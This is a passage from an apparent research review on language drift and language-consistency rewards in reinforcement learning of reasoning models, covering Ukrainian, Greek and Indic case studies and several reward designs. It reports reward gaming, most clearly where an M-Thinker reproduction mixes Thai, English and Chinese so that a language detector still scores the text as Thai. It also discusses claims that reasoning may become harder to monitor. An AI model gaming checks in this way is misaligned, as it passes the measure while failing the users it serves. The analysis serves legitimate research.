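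All three kept the model in Ukrainian, but their accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than plain GRPO's. They retained about half of its improvement over the untrained model. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because every run that kept Ukrainian scored between 62% and 66%, while the two that lost it, including the one with added Korean problems, scored 70.9% and 72.1%.

Those scores count a correct solution in English as a success. Someone who can't read English would find very few of the answers behind the 70.9% of much use, apart from the final number, and would be far better served by the models that stayed in Ukrainian. Staying in Ukrainian therefore means a loss of 7 to 9 points only for someone who would have accepted English.

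The trade-off between accuracy and language consistency may not be fixed either. *LANG* (2026) also reports that training without a language constraint raises accuracy and lowers consistency. However, its method, which gives the model hints in the language of the problem and rewards consistency, kept the reasoning almost entirely in that language and still improved the reasoning. Llama's Thai run is another reason to doubt that the trade-off is fixed. With no language term, accuracy rose by 16.3 points, nearly as much as in the Ukrainian run, while 84.1% of the words stayed Thai.

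### A model that kept its Greek

Rewarding only correct answers does not always make a model stop using the user's language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, the requested answer format and finishing within the length limit. The share of Greek reasoning went from 97.98% to 98.22%, although they had expected it to fall and had fixed their criteria in advance. A control model that received random rewards ended at 98.06%.

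The training clearly had an effect, since the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%. But both factors in the two-choice formula were small. At the start, only about 2% of the reasoning was not in Greek. If samples in training resembled those in the test, only about 15% of the groups of eight would have contained at least one such response. English also offered little advantage. On a set of 1,000 Greek problems, the original Qwen, which never reasoned in Greek, scored 77.2%, and the best fine-tuned version scored 76.5%.

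The run was also short, a single pass over 2,000 prompts, many of which were in English and called for English reasoning. It is good evidence that a model can keep meeting a requirement the reward omits, but a longer run might have revealed an effect too weak to notice in this one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested.

### Three theorems about language drift

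A model can also stay in the same language and become harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this wider problem, in which a model's text moves away from ordinary human language. They measure it by comparing the model $\pi$ with a distribution $P$ that describes what people would write. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, the drift is

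$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model. It grows when the model gives less probability to something that people might write, and it is infinite if the model gives any such text zero probability.

In a footnote, Sullivan and Koller doubt whether language mixing counts as drift in this sense, because bilingual people also mix languages. This doubt is reasonable for natural code-switching but harder to defend for Llama's English replies to Ukrainian problems. People would usually answer such problems in Ukrainian, and the trained model had almost stopped doing so.

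Sullivan and Koller first prove that training on verifiable rewards permits unlimited drift, so readable reasoning is free to move in the sense used above. In their proof, they take the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, attach the best answer to it, and give this combination more and more of the model's probability. The reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer, while the drift grows without limit. This establishes that such a path exists, but they note that the reward does not itself cause a model to take it.

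The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. The training loss compares the model with a fixed body of text, so a model whose loss never rises can't move arbitrarily far from that text. The limit may still be too loose to keep the model answering in the user's language. Llama 2 stopped answering in Korean after Meta fine-tuned it, and its drift could easily have stayed within the limit.

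The third theorem is the most worrying. For any limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a larger limit $\delta$ that allows a higher maximum reward:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) > \max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi).$$

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot restrain language drift without giving up some reward, and that reasoning may become harder to monitor as models improve. In their proof, the best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer. Its drift is infinite because people sometimes give other answers. Mixing a little of this model into the highest-scoring model within the drift limit raises the reward. The mixture must then exceed the limit, because no model within the limit could score higher.

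### Does high reward require unreadable text?

The cook's question shows what the third theorem leaves open. Suppose people answer "750 grams" 90% of the time and make a mistake the other 10%. A model explains its answers just as people do but makes fewer mistakes. If it is wrong once in a thousand times, its drift is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37.$$

The drift is about 1.06 if the model is wrong once in a million times, and infinite if it is never wrong. Its explanations are equally readable in each case. A model that always gives the same fluent explanation also has infinite drift, because people would word it in other ways.

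The measured drift depends on the direction of the divergence. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains, the direction that Sullivan and Koller use penalises a model for giving too little probability to text that the reference supports. The reverse direction penalises it for writing text that is unlikely under the reference, which is closer to what "unreadable" means. In that direction, a model that is always right and writes as people do when they are right has a drift of only $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11, so a finite limit on drift would be compatible with the highest possible reward.

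This narrowing was already known. Korbak and Perez (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution. The collapse reduces variety across responses, but it doesn't necessarily make any single response harder to read.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, they say, a model that kept human-like reasoning but gave correct answers would be attaching right answers to wrong arguments, so its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead write the correct arguments that people rarely produce. A rare proof can still be readable, and under the paper's assumptions the human distribution gives every such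 proof some probability.

The theorem therefore does not show that high reward requires unreadable text. It also does not explain why Llama does worse when kept in Ukrainian; the gap between the two languages is a simpler explanation. Strange text might still help models solve some problems, but showing this would take experiments, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem.

### Experiments on three small models

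They did test whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with each method on GSM8K in English, using five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. Three other small models then received part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted which answer it was leading to. On the paper's summary measure, a negative number means that reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow. Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02.

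Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma got almost no answers right at the start and had to learn how to solve the problems. But with only three models, any other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain the result.

The guessing test is also an indirect measure of readability. Even after reinforcement learning, Llama solved 23% of the problems and Gemma 12%, so readers may have struggled more with confused arithmetic than with strange language. Comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy barely changed the result, which makes this explanation less likely. But supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate GSM8K's solutions, whose style the readers had probably seen before. The published examples from reinforcement learning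 are clumsy and repetitive, and one confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, but they are still recognisable English.

In a further test, the readers were models trained in the same way with different seeds. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another than their supervised counterparts, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Runs should drift apart like this when training neither enforces a requirement nor pushes the models in a particular direction. By contrast, the runs that abandoned Chinese, Korean, Thai, Japanese and Ukrainian all switched to English.

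## One multilingual model followed through three rounds of training

The Ukrainian and Greek experiments each covered a single stage of reinforcement learning. Commercial developers often reward several kinds of task at once and then keep training the same model. Gnani.AI, which develops models for Indian languages, did both. *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, by Raj and colleagues at the company, follows one model through three rounds of this training.

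The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It covers English and eight Indian ("Indic") languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted it from an open NVIDIA model and fine-tuned it on about 15 million examples, 64% of them in English. After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, the model wrote in the right script between 93.5% and 99.1% of the time in one set of tests.

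The team then ran GRPO twice, both times starting from this model. One run produced the model that Gnani.AI released, and the other produced an unreleased version called the Indic branch.

### What the released model gained and lost

The first run, mentioned earlier, had rewards for mathematics, formatted data, workplace tools and multiple choice but none for language or script. The penalty for diverging from a reference model had a weight of zero.

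After 40 steps, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems in English, had risen by 36.07 points to 84.76%. XQuAD is a reading test in which each question can be answered with a short phrase from a given passage. Its F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. F1 rose by 11.71 points on the English version but fell by 19.32 points, to 17.19, on the Indic version, which contains the same 1,190 items in translation.

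The starting model wrote 8.7% of its XQuAD-Indic answers in English, and the released model wrote 91.7%. A correct English answer usually shares no words with a Hindi reference, so it scores zero. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline mainly to this change of language. On IndicQA, a second reading test, English answers rose from 9.5% to 73.0%.

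The model could probably still read the passages. Among XQuAD-Indic answers in the right script, F1 rose from 37.69 to 61.19. But only 5.4% of the released model's answers were in the right script, down from 89.9%, and those may have been answers to the easiest questions.

The 91.7% may also slightly overstate the switch. In the eight-language sample behind that figure, the released model's F1 was 16.59. The 8.3% of answers not in English could have contributed at most 8.3 of those points, so some answers counted as English must have matched the reference, perhaps because they were numbers or dates.

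Several other Indic scores improved. On multiple-choice tests the answer is a letter, so switching to English doesn't lower the score. Translation improved too, but a translation prompt has to specify the target language. The 27.93-point rise in F1 on XorQA-Indic is harder to explain. That test has Indic questions about English passages and requires Indic answers, so a model that had stopped writing Indic languages should have done badly on it.

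Raj and colleagues propose that the mostly English training tasks improved English performance in general, while Indic tasks improved mainly when they resembled a rewarded task. XorQA-Indic also fits this account poorly, since none of the four rewarded tasks is much like it. A possible explanation is that its prompts, like translation prompts, name the language of the answer.

### Whether English answers earned more

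The team had a partial record of the rewards that wrong-language answers received in training, which helps to distinguish misspecification from misgeneralisation. They found 1,148 groups in which the model had answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indic scripts, and compared the average reward for each script within each group. Latin-script answers received 0.168 more on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.149 to 0.187.

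The difference was 0.259 for formatted data, 0.248 for workplace tools and 0.103 for multiple choice. The first two tasks account for 95% of the overall average. Their graders check things like data fields and the names of software functions, which a model can get right without writing any Hindi or Tamil.

In mathematics the difference was only 0.0006, even though mathematics was what made Llama switch out of Ukrainian. This is probably because the team classified only the text after the model's reasoning. A model can reason in English and then answer in Hindi without losing accuracy.

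The 0.168 is an association because the paired answers differ in more than their script. The Latin-script ones may also have been more accurate, or closer to the required format. Some may have been Hindi written in Latin letters, which the fine-tuning data included. The figure also depends on excluding answers shorter than 20 characters. Without that filter, it drops to 0.066, and in mathematics Indic answers score higher by 0.082. A better test would translate each answer and score it again, which the team has not done.

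Even so, an association is enough for GRPO to make Latin script more likely. The size of this effect is unknown because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In fresh samples, 1.7% of groups contained both scripts at step 20 and 0.9% at step 30. By step 40 none did, so GRPO had no group in which it could reward an Indic-script answer over a Latin-script one.

This record counts against goal misgeneralisation, because the model produced English answers in training and they received at least as much reward on average as the Indic ones. It is the clearest case so far of misspecification in the narrow sense.

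### A habit that the reward did pay for

The same run also changed a behavior that the reward measured. The mathematics grader checks for a final answer inside a box, which the model creates with a formatting command. The starting model boxed 55.2% of its MATH answers, and the released model boxed 91.6%. Accuracy among boxed answers changed little, from 91.1% to 92.6%.

Over all 5,000 problems pooled together, accuracy rose by 34.80 points. (The 36.07 points reported earlier is an average over seven subjects.) Raj and colleagues split this gain into three parts. With $e$ for the share of answers in a box, $a$ for accuracy among boxed answers and $u$ for accuracy among the rest, before (0) and after (1) training, the gain is

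$$(e_1 - e_0)\,a_0 + e_1(a_1 - a_0) + \big[(1-e_1)u_1 - (1-e_0)u_0\big].$$

The first term, which reflects only the increase in boxing, is 33.13 points, or 95.2% of the gain. Better accuracy among boxed answers adds 1.39 points, and unboxed answers add 0.28.

This doesn't show that the starting model could already solve nearly all these problems. Some of its unboxed answers were probably wrong or unfinished, and the team has not regraded them. The share of the gain explained by increased boxing also depends on where the team counted boxes. It was 81% to 83% when they counted boxes in the whole response, including the reasoning.

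Boxing an answer and writing it in the user's script are both easy, and the starting model already did each at least some of the time. The reward counted boxing but not script. Over the same 40 steps, boxing rose from 55% to 92% on MATH, and use of the right script fell from 90% to 5% on XQuAD-Indic.

### The Indic branch

For the second run, the team added Indic prompts that set checkable requirements, such as including a certain word. The reward for these prompts was

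$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the share of requirements the answer meets, $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the share of its words in the target script, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ measures repetition. The language term ignores the reasoning, so the model could still think in English for free.

Suppose a Hindi prompt sets four requirements. An English answer that meets all four scores 1, while a Hindi answer that meets three scores 0.75 + 0.3, or 1.05. If the Hindi answer meets only two, it scores 0.8, which is less than the English answer's score. The language term therefore outweighs one missed requirement but not two.

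It has much less influence over single words. One English word in a 100-word Hindi answer lowers the reward by 0.003. In a group of eight otherwise identical answers, dividing by the standard deviation would turn that into an advantage of about −2.8. But the team kept the divisor at 0.05 or above so that trivial differences wouldn't cause large updates. This shrinks the advantage to −0.06. An answer entirely in English would still get the full penalty.

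| Test | Starting model | Released model | Indic branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | 50.44 |
| Following instructions in Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | 72.29 |
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | 86.76 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 72.92 | 74.38 | 65.42 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.35 | 61.27 | 48.21 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 66.67 | 77.26 | 63.34 |

The Indic branch recovered the reading and instruction scores and kept the gain on MATH, but it did worse than even the starting model on the last three tests. Its average across 33 measures was almost identical to the released model's, at about 66%, so an overall score would not have shown these gains and losses.

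The Indic branch improved less in its use of the right script than in its task scores. On instructions translated from English into Indic languages, the starting model used the right script in 95.1% of its answers and the Indic branch in 84.6%, even though the language term rewarded using the right script. On XQuAD-Indic, the branch gave 15.3% of its answers in English, far below the released model's 91.7% but above the original 8.7%.

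The team's papers describe this result differently. According to the abstract of *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the new reward "restores the language convention", while the later *Outside the Purview of the Reward* concludes that it did not restore script compliance. The first description is roughly right when the result is compared with the released model, and the second is right when it is compared with the starting model.

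In an earlier attempt, the team used only Indic prompts and rewarded only Indic output, and the model began answering English prompts in Indic scripts. This is the same ambiguity as in English-only fine-tuning, with the languages reversed. The final mixture therefore included 1,509 English prompts, 9.9% of the total, for which the language term rewarded Latin script.

The effect of training also depended on how the prompt asked for the language. When a prompt named Hindi as the language to use, the share of answers in the right script rose from 38.4% to 90.5% in 20 steps. When the prompt only implied the language or referred to it indirectly, the share stayed near zero.

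### A judge that could see the whole answer

In the second round, the team replaced the checking programs with an AI judge of helpfulness. Unlike a program that looks for a number in a box, this judge reads the whole answer, including its language. Nearly three-quarters of its training examples came from the team's own Indic data.

Twenty steps of training against the judge cut the Indic branch's F1 on XQuAD-Indic from 50.44 to 17.67. The released model had scored almost exactly the same, but for a different reason. Raj and colleagues found that the Indic branch still produced the correct phrase about as often as before, but now put it inside a sentence. If a 20-word sentence contains both words of a two-word reference answer, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

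Many users would be happy with the full sentence, so the score overstates the harm, although software that needs the bare phrase would fail. The team suspects that the judge scored fuller answers higher but has not measured this. They conclude more broadly that training may not preserve a behaviour even when the grader can detect it.

They also argue that the loss had little to do with language, because in the same run the model's score on following instructions built around Indic texts rose from 60.00 to 63.96. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* supports this by saying that both tests supply a passage. But Raj and colleagues report in the companion paper that the instruction test supplies none, so the tests differ in a way the argument doesn't account for.

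Translation into English did suffer a real language failure. The share of output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often just copied the Indic source text. The reward in this round added 0.25 for answering in the script of the prompt and subtracted 0.15 for a clear mismatch. If a Hindi source text made the whole prompt count as Hindi, this rule would have penalised a correct English translation. The rule may have contributed to the failure, though the team does not make this connection.

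### Recovering the habit without a reward

The third round used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The judge-trained model was the student and the Indic branch was the teacher. The student generated an answer, which no grader scored. At every token, training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for the 64 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability.

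After 20 steps, F1 on XQuAD-Indic had risen back to 47.13, recovering 90% of the loss from the judge training. The median answer was 26 characters long, compared with the teacher's 18. The prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the student relearned short answers to reading questions without training on any. Averaging the weights of the two models, which takes less compute, recovered only 32% of the loss.

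A reward covers only what its designers thought to include, but a teacher's probabilities also reflect unwritten preferences, such as the language and length of an answer. The student learns the teacher's faults in the same way. It answered in an Indic script 83.2% of the time on XQuAD-Indic, and distillation lowered its score on Indic grade-school mathematics by 4.8 points.

### How much weight the case can bear

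The comparison between the two branches can't isolate the effect of the language term, because the second run also had new tasks, a repetition penalty, reserved English prompts, groups of 8 answers instead of 16, and the minimum divisor. Any of these might have produced the recovery or the drawbacks. Each main run also used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the team repeated the runs.

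Differences in testing may be an even larger problem. The team tested the models weeks apart and could not recover which versions of the test software they had used. On the instructions built around Indic texts, the same released model scored 28.66, 33.05 and 63.88 on three occasions. Its share of answers in the right script was 5.4% on the first occasion and 54.2% on the third. The 35-point spread in scores is wider than the Indic branch's 27-point advantage on the same test, so the results are weak evidence about either branch.

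Gnani.ai's model card for the released model, *gnani-evon-v3.3-30B-A3B* (2026), raises a similar doubt. It gives an F1 of 64.59 on XQuAD-Indic, where the papers give 17.19, and presents this kind of reading task as the model's strongest competitive position. The higher figure is close to the 61.19 that the model scored when it happened to answer in the right script. The company doesn't explain the gap, but the card recommends telling the model to reply in the language and script of the question, and an instruction like that during testing could explain it. If it does, one sentence in the prompt can recover most of the lost score.

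A company studying its own product has an interest in the result, but these papers contradict its marketing. The team also reports that one of its earlier comparisons used the wrong starting checkpoint, which made the gain on AIME 2025 look like 40.00 points when it was 1.46. Outside researchers can test the released model, but not the starting model or the Indic branch.

The rise in English answers from 8.7% to 91.7% is too large to dismiss as noise, and IndicQA showed the same pattern. The explanation for the rise is less certain. To test it, the team would need to repeat the first run over several seeds, changing only the language term. They suggest a related experiment that would separate the effect of the added Indic tasks from that of the new reward terms.

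## Adding a language term to the reward, and how models game it

DeepSeek has made the comparison that Gnani.AI's results call for, training one model with and without a reward for language. Its earlier model R1-Zero, trained without one, sometimes combined English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the mix of languages in the base model's training text. For R1 itself, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

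$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of reasoning}}.$$

DeepSeek adds the language term directly to the rest of the reward, so reasoning entirely in the right language adds as much reward as a correct answer. The term covers only the reasoning, not the answer the user is meant to read.

To measure the term's effect, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that it had trained to imitate R1. The model's language consistency stayed stable with the term and gradually declined without it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but programming scores were lower with the term, a loss that DeepSeek plots and describes only as slight. DeepSeek kept the term because people prefer readable reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out the term caused the decline, but it doesn't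 show how much the term lowered the scores of R1, which is almost a hundred times larger.

### Other ways to write the term

*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a smaller reward. In early runs without a language term, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and used fastText to label the problem, the reasoning and the answer. A response in the required format then earned

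$$r = 0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{all three labels match}],$$

minus a small penalty if it was close to the length limit. Mistral reports that this was enough to keep the models in the user's language without hurting their reasoning, even in languages outside the training set.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, use a penalty instead. Their model, M-Thinker, receives

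$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the language or format is wrong,} \\ \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1+a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The language counts as right only if a detector finds only the question's language in both the reasoning and the answer. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is an AI judge's rating of how well the intermediate results match those in the model's own English solution.

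*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0.1 for an incorrect one, provided the response is in the right language, follows the format and does not repeat itself. Any other response gets 0.

In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) train a financial model for Chinese and English. They give 2 points for a correct answer and −1.5 for an incorrect one, and subtract 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English makes up at least 80% of the tokens. The deduction discourages heavy mixing, but it ignores the language of the question, so an English reply to a Chinese question is not penalized for its language.

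The table shows the reward each design gives a well-formatted response written entirely in one language. It leaves out R1's separate format reward. The FEVO values are for a Chinese question, with an English reply in the wrong-language columns.

| Design | Correct, right language | Correct, wrong language | Incorrect, right language | Incorrect, wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
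| Magistral | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| M-Thinker | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| R3S | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| FEVO | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The two middle columns show which requirement takes priority when a response meets only one. Magistral's reward strongly favours the correct answer in the wrong language, R1's scores the two equally, and M-Thinker's and R3S's favour the incorrect answer in the right language.

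### How large a bonus must be

In the earlier two-choice model, which solves 80% of its problems in English and 65% in Ukrainian, a bonus of $\lambda$ for every Ukrainian response favours Ukrainian only if it is above 0.15. If only correct responses earn the bonus, Ukrainian averages $0.65(1+\lambda)$ against 0.80 for English, and the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{0.80}{0.65} - 1 \approx 0.23.$$

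The bonus has to be larger because the model receives it on only 65% of its Ukrainian responses. The difference grows for languages in which the model is weak. With success rates of 35% in English and 20% in Ukrainian, the gap is still 15 points, so an unconditional bonus still needs to exceed only 0.15, but a bonus given only for correct answers needs to exceed 0.75.

R1's language term is worth up to 1, far more than the example requires. Magistral's bonus of 0.1 is too small. A correct answer is worth 0.9 in Magistral's reward, so the bonus would have to exceed 0.135 to make answering in Ukrainian the better choice. With a bonus of 0.1, the average reward is 0.82 for answering in English and 0.785 for answering in Ukrainian. That bonus is enough only if the accuracy gap between the languages is less than about 11 percentage points.

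FEVO's penalty would be slightly too small even if it applied to every response in the wrong language. A correct answer scores 3.5 more than an incorrect one, so a 15-percentage-point gap in accuracy is worth 0.525 in expected reward, which exceeds the penalty of 0.5. The gap doesn't matter under M-Thinker and R3S because a well-formed Ukrainian response, even an incorrect one, always scores higher than an English one.

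These thresholds are based on average rewards, but standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, which can make a small bonus much more powerful. Suppose that out of 100 problems, the model solves 65 in either language, 15 only in English and 20 in neither. Half the responses to each problem are in Ukrainian, and each of those earns a bonus of 0.1. Ukrainian responses then score 0.1 higher on 85 problems, for a total lead of 8.5, and English responses score 0.9 higher on 15, for a total lead of 13.5. But each group contains only two different rewards, each given to half the responses, so GRPO turns both the 0.1 and the 0.9 differences into advantages of +1 and −1. Ukrainian responses get the positive advantage on 85 of the 100 problems, so training favors Ukrainian even though English earns more reward on average.

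If responses are instead correct or incorrect by chance, most groups contain correct and incorrect answers in both languages, and the threshold stays close to 0.15. Real training probably falls between these cases. Mistral does not divide by each group's standard deviation, so its bonus does not get this boost.

A language bonus of 0.1 has given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested one, with 0.9 for a correct answer, on two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The questions were in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. By the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter model responded fully in the right language 90% to 99.5% of the time in four of these languages, but never in Korean. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate was 0.00% in all five.

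Liu and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same size of bonus, but first fine-tuned the model on different examples. The model kept the other four languages but again lost Korean. With a bonus this small, the result seems to depend on details that a developer might not think to check.

The strict penalty did much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. After one round of training, the smaller M-Thinker's responses were fully in the right language 99.2% of the time. When they removed the language term, this fell to 0.00% and the model answered every question in English. Its accuracy rose from 35.6% to 50.2%, so switching to English earned it more reward for correctness. This is stronger evidence of misspecification than the comparison between Gnani.AI's two models, because here only the language term changed.

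### Languages the model hardly uses

A language bonus can't help if the model never produces the target language. If all eight responses in a GRPO group are in English, none receives the bonus, so raising it from 0.1 to 1,000 has no effect.

Rarity may partly explain the result in Korean. Before reinforcement learning, only 0.64% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to Korean test questions were fully in Korean. At that rate, 5% of groups of eight responses would contain one. Thai started at 4.1%, which would put at least one Thai response in 29% of groups, and the small bonus raised the share of responses fully in Thai to 90%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues had selected training questions that the model had answered correctly in the right language at least once in eight attempts. It also doesn't explain why the bonus failed for the smaller model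 in French, since half of that model's responses to French questions were already fully in French beforehand.

When a rare response in the target language appears, the reward design determines whether training makes such responses more likely. Suppose the target is Korean and a group contains one incorrect response in Korean, four correct ones in English and three incorrect ones in English. If the reward gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using Korean, the Korean response scores 0.1 against an average of 0.46. Its advantage is −0.83, so training makes Korean even rarer. Under M-Thinker's rule, the Korean response scores 0 and the others score −1, so its advantage is +2.65. The strict penalty can therefore make a language more common from very few examples. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the model still reached 99.2% consistency, even though only 0.25% of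 its responses were fully in Korean at the start.

However, a test score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't learn to respond in a language. Liu and colleagues' two Qwen3 models scored 0.0% for language consistency before training, and the 0.1 bonus raised both to 99.9%. Their own method tells the model to respond in the target language during training. If they also did this when testing the bonus, the instruction could have produced the target-language samples for the bonus to reward.

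A model can also write in the right language but never find the correct answer. All its responses in that language then earn the same reward, which may teach it to stay in the language but can't teach it to solve the problem. When this happened in Liu and colleagues' training, they gave the model roughly the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and asked it to respond again in the target language. In about 70% to 80% of these cases, at least one new response was correct. Training with these hints raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's test responses that were both correct and in the right language from 44.1% to 46.5%, without hints during the test.

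Even an effective language term may not carry over to languages outside the training set. The smaller M-Thinker was not trained on Vietnamese or on Arabic, the cook's language. After the first round of training, it responded fully in Vietnamese 99% of the time but fully in Arabic only 33% of the time. After a second round, the Arabic figure fell to 11%. The reward was right for every question it scored, so this failure is closer to misgeneralisation than to misspecification. Training can also produce the opposite error. When Gnani.AI initially trained on Indic prompts alone, its model gave Indic answers to English questions.

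### How M-Thinker passed a Thai test

When the reward includes a language term, training can favour text that passes the language check but isn't what the user wanted. This is reward gaming, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what it was meant to measure. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found reward gaming when they reproduced M-Thinker's training on two Qwen3 models.

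In one example, a question in Thai asks for the probability that a randomly chosen odd number below 2010 has a reciprocal with a finite decimal expansion. The model correctly works out that only five of the 1,005 odd numbers qualify, but its reasoning switches between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. At one point it introduces a count with the Thai word for "number", gives the total with a Chinese word, and then checks it in English. Few Thai readers could follow it. But langdetect, the language-identification library used in the reward, gave the whole response a 0.9999995 probability of being Thai.

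That number is the detector's confidence that Thai is the single language that best explains the text, not the share of words that are Thai. The confidence can be high even when the text is mixed. Suppose a detector finds 100 pieces of evidence, of which 60 favour Thai over English by two to one and 40 favour English over Thai by two to one. Multiplied together, they favour Thai by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. The detector is then more than 99.9999% confident, although 40% of the evidence favours English. M-Thinker's rule was supposed to exclude mixed text by requiring the detector to find only one language, but in this example langdetect returned only Thai.

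Wang and colleagues blame the combination of this check with the reward for matching the English solution. The model reasoned better in English and Chinese, and the AI judge gave higher scores for intermediate results like those in the English solution. A response could get those scores and avoid the penalty by including enough Thai to satisfy the detector. GRPO reinforces whichever sampled responses score highest, so the model could learn to do this without any intention to deceive.

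Wang and colleagues also trained the same Qwen3 models without the judge, using a 0.1 bonus and a whole-response language check, and this was largely effective. That makes a simpler explanation, that the model was just bad at Thai, less likely to be sufficient, although the two training methods differed in other ways.

The example is probably not unique, judging by the scores. Wang and colleagues counted a response as successful if it was correct and a minimum share of its lines was in the right language. When they raised this minimum from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's success rate fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while that of the model trained with the simple bonus fell only from 31.6% to 27.2%. Many of M-Thinker's correct responses must therefore have had between 5% and 20% of their lines in another language.

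Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used different base models, so the original M-Thinker may not have mixed languages as much as their results suggest. M-Thinker's reported consistency of 99% can't settle the question, because Zhang and colleagues measured it with the same rule they used in the reward. The detector would miss the same kinds of language mixing in the test that it missed in training.

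DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for its reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit their errors during long reinforcement learning. When it used one to score helpfulness, the reward rose while performance in programming contests fell. Langdetect and fastText are much simpler, but they also learn from examples and make mistakes, so a reward that relies on them can be exploited in the same way.

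### Rewarding similarity of meaning

A reward for meaning can also favour mixed text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples so that it could reliably produce the right script, then rewarded it for text close in meaning to a reference. They measured closeness with a multilingual embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

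An embedding model that works well across languages gives a sentence and its translation similar numbers. A Tibetan headline with a few Chinese words might therefore score as well as one written entirely in Tibetan. To prevent this, the researchers added a check of which script each character belongs to:

$$R = 1.5\,R_{\text{similarity}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{language}}.$$

The language reward is 1 for consistent text and 0 for mixed text. The researchers added it as a precaution and do not report a run in which the model gamed a reward based on similarity alone.

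The developers call the check a hard constraint, but under their formula a high similarity reward can outweigh failing it. A mixed headline with a similarity reward of 0.9 gets a total reward of 1.35, while a pure Tibetan one with a similarity reward of 0.2 gets 1.3. A mixed headline scores higher whenever its similarity reward is greater by more than two-thirds of a point, which is probably rare among responses from the same model. They could make the constraint hard by giving mixed text no reward at all, as R3S does.

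### What finer checks change

A check that passes or fails a whole response doesn't reward improvements that leave the result unchanged. If responses with 20% and 0% English both pass, they earn the same language reward, so nothing encourages the model to remove the remaining English. If a half-Thai response and an entirely English one both fail, the half-Thai one earns nothing extra for being closer to the goal.

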